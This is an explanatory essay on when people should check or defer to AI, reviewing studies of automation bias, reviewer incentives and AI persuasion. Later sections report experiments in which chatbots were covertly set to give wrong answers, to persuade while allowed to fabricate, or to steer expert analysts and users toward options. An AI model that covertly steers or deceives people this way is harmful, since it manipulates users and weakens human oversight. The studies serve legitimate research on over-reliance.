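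Showing that errors are rare takes many questions, though. If a system answers 300 randomly chosen questions without a mistake, a tester can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 without a mistake. The result applies only to the version tested and to similar questions, so an update can make it out of date. A track record, like the scoring of a counterfactual oracle, also cannot cover questions that no later result settles.

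### An AI that diagnoses better than physicians

A study that Microsoft researchers published in *Science* in October 2026 gives an example of a strong track record. Their system, MAI-DxO, uses several AI "doctors" that propose diagnoses and challenge each other's. In a simulated case, it asks questions and orders tests before settling on a diagnosis. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), it correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that there were 304 of these cases and physicians without references got 22% right. On cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

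On these figures, a generalist with a similar case would usually do better to accept the system's diagnosis than to substitute their own. Suppose the generalist finds the right diagnosis 36% of the time after rejecting a wrong one, which is probably generous because the cases the AI gets wrong are likely to be harder than average. By the rejection-ratio condition, the generalist would improve on the AI only by rejecting its wrong diagnoses at nearly 14 times the rate at which they rejected its right ones.

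However, simulated cases leave out much of a doctor's work. A written case contains symptoms that somebody has already noticed and recorded, while real patients forget symptoms, describe them vaguely or mention them only as they leave. Journals publish hard cases because they are unusual. Most patients have something common, and a system good at spotting rare diseases might raise too many alarms about them. The emergency cases partly address this, but they are also simulations. Even with a correct diagnosis, the choice of treatment depends on what the patient wants.

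The comparison may also make the AI look better than it is. 박 cites a point from the technology site TechCrunch that specialists or teams normally handle cases this hard, while the physicians in the study were generalists. Microsoft has begun research with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The published figures compare the AI alone with physicians alone, so they don't measure how well physicians would use its advice.

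### When a check is worth its cost

A more accurate AI also gives people less reason to check it. Let *p* be the probability that an answer is wrong, *d* the probability that a check catches the error, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking pays if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a wrong answer costs $1,000, a check catches 60% of errors, and each check takes $6 worth of time. Checking then pays only if more than 1% of answers are wrong. If the AI is wrong 0.1% of the time, a $6 check prevents an average loss of only 60 cents. Better explanations could reduce the time a check takes, which would lower the 1% threshold. This calculation leaves out the losses from mistakenly rejecting right answers, which make checking less worthwhile.

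If users ask this AI a million questions, about 1,000 answers will be wrong, costing them $1 million in total. Checking every answer would cost $6 million and prevent only $600,000 of losses. Leaving the answers unchecked is therefore the right choice for the group as well as for each user, as long as the errors are unrelated and each user bears their own losses.

This changes when many people receive the same wrong answer. Suppose 1,000 people ask whether two common drugs are safe to take together, and all get the same answer, which has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. A check is still worth only 60 cents to each person, so no individual has enough reason to spend $6 on one. But a wrong answer would cost them $1 million in total, so a single check is worth $600 to the group, provided that whoever finds the error can warn the others. Shared errors can also do more damage than the same number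 of separate ones. For example, one farmer who plants the wrong crop loses money, but if a whole region plants it, there may be a food shortage.

A second AI could check answers much more cheaply. If each check costs 5 cents and the second AI repeats 60% of the first AI's mistakes, it can catch at most 40% of them. Catching 40% would still prevent an average loss of 40 cents per answer. The second AI would miss the mistakes that both systems make. If most other systems make them too, these are also the mistakes most likely to affect many people at once.

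The individual calculation also fails when somebody else bears the loss. Suppose a landlord uses an AI to screen tenants, and a wrong rejection costs the applicant $900 and the landlord $100. If 5% of the AI's answers are wrong, a $6 check that catches 60% of errors prevents an average loss of $30, but saves the landlord only $3 of that. Checking is worthwhile for the landlord only if more than 10% of the answers are wrong, but it is worthwhile for the landlord and applicant combined if more than 1% are.

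Users also need to know a system's error rate before they can decide whether to check its answers, and few could measure it themselves. Testing a system on 3,000 questions at $6 each would cost $18,000, which is far too much for one person with one question but less than 2 cents per answer when spread over a million answers. A developer, employer or regulator could therefore pay for tests that make it reasonable for individuals to defer.

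### Paying people to stay vigilant

Some organisations instead employ people to check every answer, and must give them a reason to do it carefully. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on the "human-AI contracting paradox". When an AI is rarely wrong, a reviewer who approves everything without looking will usually seem to have done a good job. If pay depends on whether the final answers are right, the payments needed to keep reviewers checking rise as errors become rarer, roughly in inverse proportion to the error rate.

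A simplified calculation with the same numbers shows why. Suppose a firm cannot see whether a reviewer checks, so it pays a fixed sum for each right answer and nothing for a wrong one. Checking takes $6 worth of effort and raises the chance of being paid by *p* × *d*, so the reviewer will check only if the payment is more than $6 / (*p* × *d*).

| AI error rate | Average loss that one check prevents | Smallest payment per right answer that makes checking worth the reviewer's effort |
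|---|---|---|
| 10% | $60 | $100 |
| 1% | $6 | $1,000 |
| 0.1% | $0.60 | $10,000 |

The firm has to make this payment for almost every answer, because almost every answer is right. At an error rate of 10%, it would spend about $96 per answer to prevent $60 of losses, even though the check takes only $6 worth of effort. Employing a reviewer under this scheme is profitable only if the AI is wrong more than about 12.6% of the time. At error rates between 1% and 12.6%, checking is worth the effort, but the firm would lose money by paying for it this way.

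Paying reviewers differently can narrow this gap. The firm could plant known errors in 5% of the answers and pay $200 for each one a reviewer caught. At a 60% catch rate, the firm would pay an average of $6 per answer, which equals the cost of the reviewer's effort. This works only if reviewers can't tell the planted errors from real ones. At error rates below 1%, checking every answer would still cost more than it saved.

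Wharton's summary lists three responses that may be rational for a firm: limiting or delaying its use of advanced AI, relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Some evidence suggests that less reliable AI does keep people engaged. In research by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, as described by Harvard's D3, recruiters with a worse AI spent more time on each job application and checked the AI's claims, while those with a better AI worked faster and delegated more. Dell'Acqua did not recommend simply using worse AI, and doing so would reduce accuracy wherever people failed to correct its mistakes.

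Bastani and Cachon's research also suggests that an AI with predictable weaknesses is easier to oversee than one whose errors are spread evenly across its answers. Suppose an AI is wrong 1% of the time, but all its errors fall in a tenth of its answers that reviewers can recognise, such as those about recent changes in the law. The error rate in that tenth is 10%, so each check there prevents an average of $60 in losses. Reviewers can skip the other 90% of answers and still catch as many errors as by checking everything.

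These calculations treat a reviewer's skill as fixed, but skills fade with disuse, as Bainbridge observed of plant operators. *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them. If the reviewer's chance of catching an error fell from 60% to 30%, the error rate above which checking is worthwhile would double from 1% to 2%. An AI that was wrong 1.5% of the time would then no longer be worth checking, even though its answers had not improved. The World Economic Forum article recommends regular practice without the AI, as pilots practise flying without autopilot. Employers would have to add the cost of that practice to the cost of each check.

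## Experiments in which the AI gives wrong answers

In several recent experiments, participants caught fewer than 60% of an AI's errors. Researchers measure this by asking questions to which they know the answers, having an AI give wrong answers, and counting how often people act on them. Most of these experiments use an AI that is wrong far more often than the products people normally use.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

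Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave participants seven puzzles that tempt people into a particular mistake. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Most participants could consult a version of ChatGPT built into the survey. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to about half the puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short explanation each time.

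In the first study, 121 people worked without the chatbot and got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Another 238 could use it, and did so on slightly more than half of the puzzles. This group got 71.0% right where the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% where it was set to be wrong. When people consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The group with the chatbot was also more confident in its answers than the group without it (77% compared with 65%). Although the chatbot was wrong half the time, access to it raised average accuracy from about 46% to 51%.

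Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Across their three studies, they classified 73.2% of the cases in which someone consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer as surrender. But the classification depends only on the participant's final answer, so it would include people who worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing, and people who would have fallen for the tempting answer anyway. The latter must have been common, since people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Participants did not give an answer before consulting the chatbot, so the studies cannot distinguish these people from those who adopted its answer with minimal scrutiny.

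The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm, because it comes from comparing randomly assigned groups. It is an average for everyone who had access to the chatbot, and includes puzzles where they didn't consult it. If the wrong answers affected accuracy only on puzzles where people consulted the chatbot, accuracy on those puzzles fell by about 27 percentage points. That is a large effect, but much smaller than the 79.8% follow rate suggests.

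In the second study, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit made them less accurate whether the chatbot was right or wrong, but there was no clear evidence that it changed how well they told right answers from wrong ones. In the third study, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also rejected fewer of its right answers, 7.8% compared with 12.4%, so they were better at judging the answers, not just more suspicious of them. Because the same people received both the money and the feedback, the study cannot show which of the two helped.

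### Giving up on "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) measured how often people decline to answer a question when an AI's answer is available. Its five experiments had 3,132 participants in total, who all faced the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers picked details that people seldom write about online so that the language model Step 3.5 Flash would get them wrong, and it almost always did.

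In the first experiment, participants could ask the model each question. It failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so the later experiments showed participants its answers from the first. In the last experiment, these answers appeared automatically. In the final three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer.

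| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Declined, no AI, money at stake | Declined, with AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b (310 people) | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 (812 people) | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 (843 people) | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (853 people) | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

When no money was at stake, the share of right answers fell from 27.5% without the AI to 9.2% with it. The AI's wrong answers must therefore have replaced more than "I don't know" responses, and some participants must have given up answers that they knew or would have guessed correctly. People with the AI were also much more confident. In experiment 2, the only one that measured confidence, their average without money at stake was 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for people without the AI.

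Marcoccia and colleagues preregistered the prediction that money would make people decline to answer more often, but that this effect would be weaker when the AI was available. The second part of the prediction failed in all three experiments that tested it. In experiment 3, for example, money raised the share of declined questions by nine percentage points without the AI and by six with it, a difference that was not significant. The relative increase was larger with the AI, where the share rose from 2% to 8%.

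Financial incentives also led people to consult the AI less and get more answers right, but access to the AI still left them worse off. In experiment 3, paid participants with the AI answered 16% of questions correctly, declined to answer 8% and so got about 76% wrong. They lost an average of 6 cents per question, compared with about half a cent for paid participants without the AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice cannot have been sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had chosen questions on which this model would fail. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered the same questions correctly when the researchers tested them, although all three missed the hardest one, about a car in an Italian comedy. A person used to such models could reasonably expect a right answer.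 The experiments do show that people did not notice when this expectation was mistaken, and that seeing an answer could displace something they already knew. Whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right remains untested, though that would mostly be an improvement.

### Assistants that are wrong every time

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether people learn to ignore an assistant that keeps misleading them. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts on their own, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, each participant had an assistant that always argued for the right answer, always argued for the wrong answer, or was right half the time.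 In the fifth, the assistant always argued against the participant's own answer.

| Experiment | Told the right answer after each conversation? | Switched in the fifth conversation, after four right answers | Switched in the fifth conversation, after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 (106 students) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
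| 3 (97 students) | No | 38% | 48% |

Participants who learned the right answers came to rely less on the bad assistant, while those who did not relied on it about as much as on the good one. Switching rates were lower in experiment 3 because the fifth question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant always argued for a wrong answer. In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant had been very unsure about, and the assistant argued for the right answer about half the time.

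Even with feedback, learning was incomplete. In experiment 1, people with the bad assistant rated how often it was wrong at 5.6 on a seven-point scale, yet 61% adopted its last answer. When there are only two options, an adviser who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because people can choose the other option. Four conversations may have been too few for people to count on the assistant being wrong every time.

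Participants asked probing questions in about half of the conversations across all the experiments. Experiment 3 also included a group that saw only a one-line hint stating the supposedly correct answer, without reasons. On the fifth question, 17% of this group switched answers, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. If people had simply been deferring to the AI, the hint should have worked about as well, so much of the assistant's influence must have come from its arguments or from the conversation itself. Telling people to engage with an AI's reasoning may not prevent this kind of over-reliance.

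Prior knowledge gave people some protection against false claims, but mainly on questions where they least needed help. Jones and colleagues pooled conversations in which the assistant's track record could not affect the result. They estimated that people who were 90% confident in their first answer were 17 percentage points more likely to yield to a true claim than to a false one. For people who were 50% confident, the gap was only about one point.

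A fourth experiment replaced the AI adviser with another participant in some conversations. People ended up agreeing with the AI adviser in 83% of conversations and with the human one in 65%, including conversations where they had agreed from the start. The human advisers were members of the public who often had to defend answers they did not understand, so a comparison with knowledgeable advisers might have given a different result.

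The researchers told the assistants, which ran on GPT-4.5 and later GPT-5, to be as persuasive as possible and allowed them to make things up. An ordinary chatbot that makes a mistake may back down when a user challenges it. The results are therefore better evidence of how far a persuasive assistant could mislead people than of how often an ordinary chatbot's mistakes would go uncorrected in a discussion.

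### Doctors and pathologists

Expertise gives people some protection against wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating to 82.3% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Experience helped a great deal, but wrong suggestions still seem to have misled many of the very experienced radiologists.

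Training in the use of AI does not remove the problem either. In a randomised trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), doctors with such training could choose whether to consult a language model's recommendations. Those whose recommendations contained planted errors diagnosed less accurately than those whose recommendations were error-free. The errors did harm, but the trial does not show whether the doctors would have done better without AI, because the control group had good AI advice.

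In another experiment, pathologists worked with a real AI that made its own mistakes. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts did this first without the AI, then again two weeks later with its estimates displayed. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold.

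Out of 560 estimates made with the AI, 38 moved from the right side of the threshold to the wrong side, in agreement with a wrong AI estimate. This 7% rate of automation bias, the study's headline figure, is close to the 6–11% in an earlier review of other medical fields. Another 29 estimates moved from the wrong side to the right one. By this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good, but an estimate can get closer to the true value and still end up on the wrong side of the threshold, and the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average. Without a time limit, their average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7.

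The 7% figure is 38 cases out of all 560 estimates, including the many for which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so it understates how susceptible the experts were to wrong advice. It may also overstate the AI's effect, because no group repeated the task without the AI. Pathologists often disagree about these percentages, and a second look alone might have changed some estimates from right to wrong.

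The number of overturned estimates was 19 both with and without a ten-second limit. But the experts gave the AI's estimates more weight when rushed, and the overturned estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 without the limit.

### Rejecting good advice

Rosbach and colleagues also noted that the experts were reluctant to accept advice that contradicted them. Other experiments with doctors suggest that the same reluctance can make them miss much of the benefit of an AI. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some doctors access to a language model while they worked through written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the trial had 50 doctors and that the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference.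 The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who did not have it.

The doctors with the model could have matched it by copying its answers, so they under-used it. They had access to it as a chatbot, and some of the gap may have come from not asking it the right questions rather than from reading its diagnoses and rejecting them.

Results have improved since then. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials. In one, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In the other, from 2026, AI help improved diagnosis whether the AI gave its opinion before or after the doctor. The doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), help from a language model raised the accuracy of 46 doctors from 70.8% to 82.6%, but they resisted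 its wrong answers less often when it gave a supporting citation.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found a similar pattern. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were more accurate than the AI and to hurt when the AI was more accurate, as we would expect from the rejection-ratio condition. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while results were more promising in tasks that involved creating something.

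Psychologists studied the rejection of good advice from machines long before chatbots. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named it "algorithm aversion" after finding that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it, even when it forecast better than the human alternative. By contrast, Logg, Minson and Moore reported in 2019 that people often preferred an algorithm's judgement to a person's in structured tasks. Rosbach and colleagues cite an average weight of advice of about 0.45 from that work, compared with about 0.3 in typical studies of human advice.

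These findings conflict less than they seem to, because participants in the aversion experiments had watched the algorithm fail. Jones and colleagues likewise found that reliance on AI assistants started high and fell only when people learned that the advice had been wrong. People who never find out about an AI's errors may therefore keep relying on it too much, while people who have seen a few may give up on a system that is still better than they are. Reliance also depends on whether people have their own answer to defend, as a pathologist does but someone trying to remember the colour of an animated turtle may not.

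### What planted errors can measure

Researchers plant errors because real ones can be too rare to study. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 readings with help from an AI that was wrong in only 120 of them. In 477 readings, the pathologists replaced a wrong diagnosis with a right one after seeing the AI's output. They became less accurate in 32 readings, and the researchers attributed 12 of those cases to pathologists adopting the AI's error.

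This trial had about 15 improvements for every loss, whereas losses outnumbered improvements in the tumour-cell experiment. The lung pathologists' AI was wrong far less often, so the difference doesn't show that they are more careful. The 12 cases of harm are 0.2% of all readings, but 10% of the readings in which the AI was wrong. The 0.2% describes how much harm the AI's errors did in the trial, and the 10% is a better guide to what might happen if the AI became less reliable.

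An experiment with many planted errors can estimate only the second kind of figure. The distinction matters for Shaw and Nave's puzzles, on which people got 45.8% right alone, 71.0% when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. If those scores stayed the same however often the chatbot was wrong, people would do better with it than without it unless it was wrong on more than about 64% of puzzles. With a chatbot that was wrong 5% of the time, they would score about 69%, so the same people who look gullible in the experiment would gain a great deal from following it.

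That calculation assumes that people would treat wrong answers the same way however rare they were. People might well check less if they rarely found a mistake, and experiments with many errors would then understate how often people follow a wrong answer when errors are rare. This seems most likely where people receive feedback, because participants who keep seeing errors have more reason to be suspicious than users of a reliable system do.

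The choice of errors could also bias the results in either direction. Shaw and Nave planted the answers that people find most tempting, and Marcoccia and colleagues asked about details that few viewers remember, so the errors in both studies were hard to catch. But errors planted at random can occur in easy cases, where an expert should spot them, while a real AI may fail mostly on cases that experts also find difficult.

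Running the experiments at realistic error rates would be expensive. To observe how people respond to 100 errors from an AI that is wrong once in a thousand answers, researchers would have to collect about 100,000 responses. Yet people's behavior at realistic error rates matters most for oversight. The paid participants in Shaw and Nave's third study rejected wrong answers at about 5.4 times the rate at which they rejected right ones. Even if they had replaced every wrong answer they rejected with the right one, people this selective would improve on an AI's accuracy only if it were right less than about 84% of the time. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the ratio would have to exceed 19. An experiment in which half the answers are wrong cannot show whether people would become that selective.

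## Experiments on judgement calls and persuasion

Many decisions at work have no single right answer. An economist may have several reasonable ways to measure productivity, and a charity may have to choose which of two sound projects to fund. If an AI influences such a choice, researchers who only count errors will not detect the influence.

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, an experiment that measures an AI agent's influence on judgement calls. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to analyse data with the agent and then recommend a policy. At each decision, a coin flip determined which of two reasonable options the agent would argue for. On the four decisions about how to do the analysis, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time.

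### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

The analysts worked with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs, on data about a fictional farming cooperative. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), about 40% of the cooperative's members had enrolled in an advisory service, and the board wanted to know whether to extend the service or close it. The service had to raise productivity by about 3–4% to be worth extending, but the board did not define productivity.

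*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the two options for each decision, and 新智元 gives the share of analysts who chose the option their agent favoured.

| Decision | Options | Chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per dollar of operating costs | 92% |
| How much each farm counts | All farms equally, or bigger producers more | 90% |
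| How to estimate the benefit | Compare changes over time in enrolled and other farms, or compare their levels and adjust for other differences | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms only, or the full membership | 81% |

Each choice could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, which was enough to carry it across the board's threshold.

Hidden instructions told the agent to raise each decision when the analysis reached it and to make the best honest case for its assigned option. They barred it from lying, inventing data or concealing unfavourable results, but allowed it to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted that option. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), none of the analysts suspected that the agent had an assigned preference.

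A coin flip determined which option the agent preferred, so analysts who ignored the agent would have agreed with it about half the time. Agreement of 86% means that the agent's preference changed the probability of choosing an option by 72 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 60 to 83. For example, if 72% of choices followed the coin and the other 28% would have been the same either way, the agent would match half of that 28% by chance, and total agreement would be 72% plus 14%, or 86%.

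In 38 cases, the analyst stated a preference before the agent gave its own. Analysts switched sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% when it agreed, a difference that Herdagdelen and colleagues calculate as 53 points. One analyst had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan before turning to the agent. The agent argued for different options on two of the decisions, and the analyst accepted its recommendation in one short sentence.

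IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect. With only 50 analysts, the experiment could have missed a moderate reduction from any of these factors.

### Influence on the final recommendation

The agent also had a randomly assigned preference about the recommendation itself, but the agent had less influence there. When the agent favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured closing it. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). They also tested whether the agent could get analysts to recommend a policy that the analysts' own estimate did not support. That effect was 23 points, also not significant (p = 0.110). The experiment was too small to distinguish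 moderate effects like these from no effect.

But the agent had already influenced the recommendation through the earlier decisions. The researchers could predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or close the service from the four coin flips about the analysis alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. This was an exploratory result from at most 50 recommendations, so it is less certain than the 72-point effect. It arose because the board's threshold largely determined the recommendation once an analyst had an estimate. An analyst could therefore reject the agent's advice about the recommendation and still reach the conclusion that its earlier advice had made likely.

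### Why this is not over-reliance

Neither option was wrong, so following the agent was not over-reliance. Herdagdelen and colleagues point out that the usual definitions of over-reliance assume a correct answer. They measured the agent's influence without one by randomising its preference.

It is also hard to fault any individual analyst. Someone with no strong view about two defensible options loses little and saves time by taking the one a capable assistant suggests. Problems arise when these choices add up, as they did in the recommendations, or when many people take the same suggestion.

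The second problem can arise without hidden instructions. KIberblick reports that when the researchers ran the agent without assigned preferences, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Suppose two analysts work separately with agents that favour the same options, and each follows the agent on 86% of decisions. They would agree on any one decision about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²) and on all four about a third of the time. Two analysts choosing at random would agree on all four 6% of the time. Analysts working without AI share textbooks and habits, so they would also agree more often than chance. Still, a board that commissioned two reports to get independent opinions might find that they agree partly because both analysts followed similar agents. IT之家 reports that the researchers warned of such a "false consensus", including in research on AI safety.

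### Persuaded or going along?

An analyst who chose the agent's option may have considered its argument and found it convincing, or may have accepted it uncritically because it was there, it sounded competent and they wanted to finish. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because every analyst who received the agent's preference also received its reasons. A group that saw only the preference would have helped. Jones and colleagues included such a group in their experiment with misleading assistants, and found that a bare hint changed far fewer answers than a conversation did.

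One of KIberblick's figures limits how much of the agreement could have been passive. On 39% of the decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even if they followed the agent on all of those, they must have followed it on at least 77% of the rest to reach 86% overall, so silence cannot account for all of the influence. But the analysts might have taken a position only by typing that they agreed, and they might have asked about alternatives without weighing them.

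The analysts' own explanations don't show whether the agent's arguments had convinced them. After the task, they filled in a questionnaire about why they had chosen each option over the other, without being able to look back at the conversation. Most of them remembered what they had decided. In their explanations, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Analysts would repeat an argument if it had convinced them, but also if they had gone along without thinking and now needed a reason.

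The 15% is weak evidence that the analysts did not know the agent had influenced them, although news reports presented it that way. The questions asked for reasons, and people who accept a good argument from a colleague often repeat it without naming the colleague. The ownership ratings are better evidence, since 52% considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's, but even that could be accurate if they had thought the arguments through. Confidence was also a poor indicator of whether analysts had followed the agent. It averaged 71 out of 100 among those who followed it on all four decisions and 73 among those who departed from it at least once.

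People gave incomplete accounts of their influences long before AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered prices. The prices influenced the estate agents' valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted this, but the estate agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the property and their professional judgement. KIberblick makes a similar comparison with anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or proposal. On 77% of the decisions in the Anthropic experiment, the agent gave its preference before the analyst had taken a position.

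Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions. A manager reading the analysts' explanations would have seen little sign of the agent's part in the work, so an expert's signature on a report is poor evidence that the expert made those decisions.

### Fewer serious flaws

The agent also seems to have improved the analyses. Eleven other analysts did the task without AI, and a blind review found serious errors of method or coding in six of their analyses (55%). The same review found such errors in three of the 50 analyses done with the agent (6%). The analysts with the agent were faster too, taking a median of 65 minutes compared with 90.

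This comparison is weaker than the others. 新智元 reports that the 11 had chosen to work without AI, and people who make that choice may differ in skill or in how they work. The group is also very small, so six flawed analyses would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 23% to 83%. But the gap is large enough that sampling chance is unlikely to explain it, and it is in the direction one would expect from an agent that writes good code.

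If the benefit is real, telling analysts to avoid the agent would remove its influence on defensible choices but lead to many more outright mistakes. A reviewer who looked only for mistakes would also prefer the analyses done with the agent, and would have no reason to notice that coin flips had determined much of their content.

### How far the result extends

Herdagdelen and colleagues told the agent to take a side. An ordinary assistant might present both options or wait for the analyst to ask, although the 91% figure suggests it would still tend to favour one. The experiment used a single task with artificial data. The analysts had passed a test on causal inference, but they were new to farming, and just under a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. People who know a field well may have firmer views about how to measure things in it.

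The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which weakens the protection that registration gives against choosing an analysis to suit the data. This matters little for an effect of 72 points, which almost any reasonable analysis would find, but it matters more for borderline results such as the effect on the recommendation.

In *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, Lasser (2026) was not surprised by the result, since researchers have long known that choices like these can strongly affect a study's findings. Lasser's main reservation is that the task was fairly value-neutral and had low stakes. The cooperative was invented, so a bad recommendation could not harm it, and few people have strong feelings about how to weight farms. Lasser expects people to be harder to influence when a task is important to them or when the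 AI's preference conflicts with their own. The 38 cases with a stated preference are some evidence that a conflicting preference does not make people harder to influence, but a preference formed half an hour earlier is easier to give up than a political conviction.

### Open and covert political persuasion

Experiments on persuasion test whether AI can change views that people already hold. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. AI's influence therefore extends to what people do with their own money.

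An earlier study led by Hackenburg, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), suggests why. It tested 19 language models in conversations about politics with nearly 77,000 people in the UK. The models tended to be most persuasive when they filled their replies with factual claims. We would expect this if people respond to evidence, but the techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A reader who checked every claim would therefore have to reject some of the reasons to change their mind, but could keep others.

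A chatbot changed people's political views much less when it hid its purpose than when it persuaded openly, according to *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a study of 3,160 people. The covert chatbot argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. This suggests that influence does not depend mainly on people lowering their guard.

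The comparison suggests that the amount of argument matters a great deal, and that people's political views do not simply drift towards those of the assistant they use every day. It doesn't show that secrecy makes arguments weaker, because a conversation devoted to a policy also gives a chatbot room to answer objections, while remarks made when a topic happens to come up may be few and short. One experiment on one economic policy also cannot rule out drift on subjects where people have weaker opinions.

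The analysts' experiment also involved a hidden preference, but its effect was very large. The main difference may be that most of the analysts had no opinion yet when the agent spoke and had to choose something within the hour. Users of the covert chatbot already had a view and could ignore its remarks without consequence. The analysts' agent also argued openly for its preferred option and hid only its reason for preferring it.

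### Advisers that work against the user

In the analysts' experiment, either choice would have served the board reasonably well. In an experiment published in *PNAS* in September 2026, Sabour, Liu and colleagues studied advisers whose hidden aim was to promote a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes the results. The 233 participants considered everyday financial and emotional decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle criticism at work. The researchers designed one of the four options for each decision to be the best. Participants rated the options before and after talking with an adviser that was either neutral or had the hidden aim.

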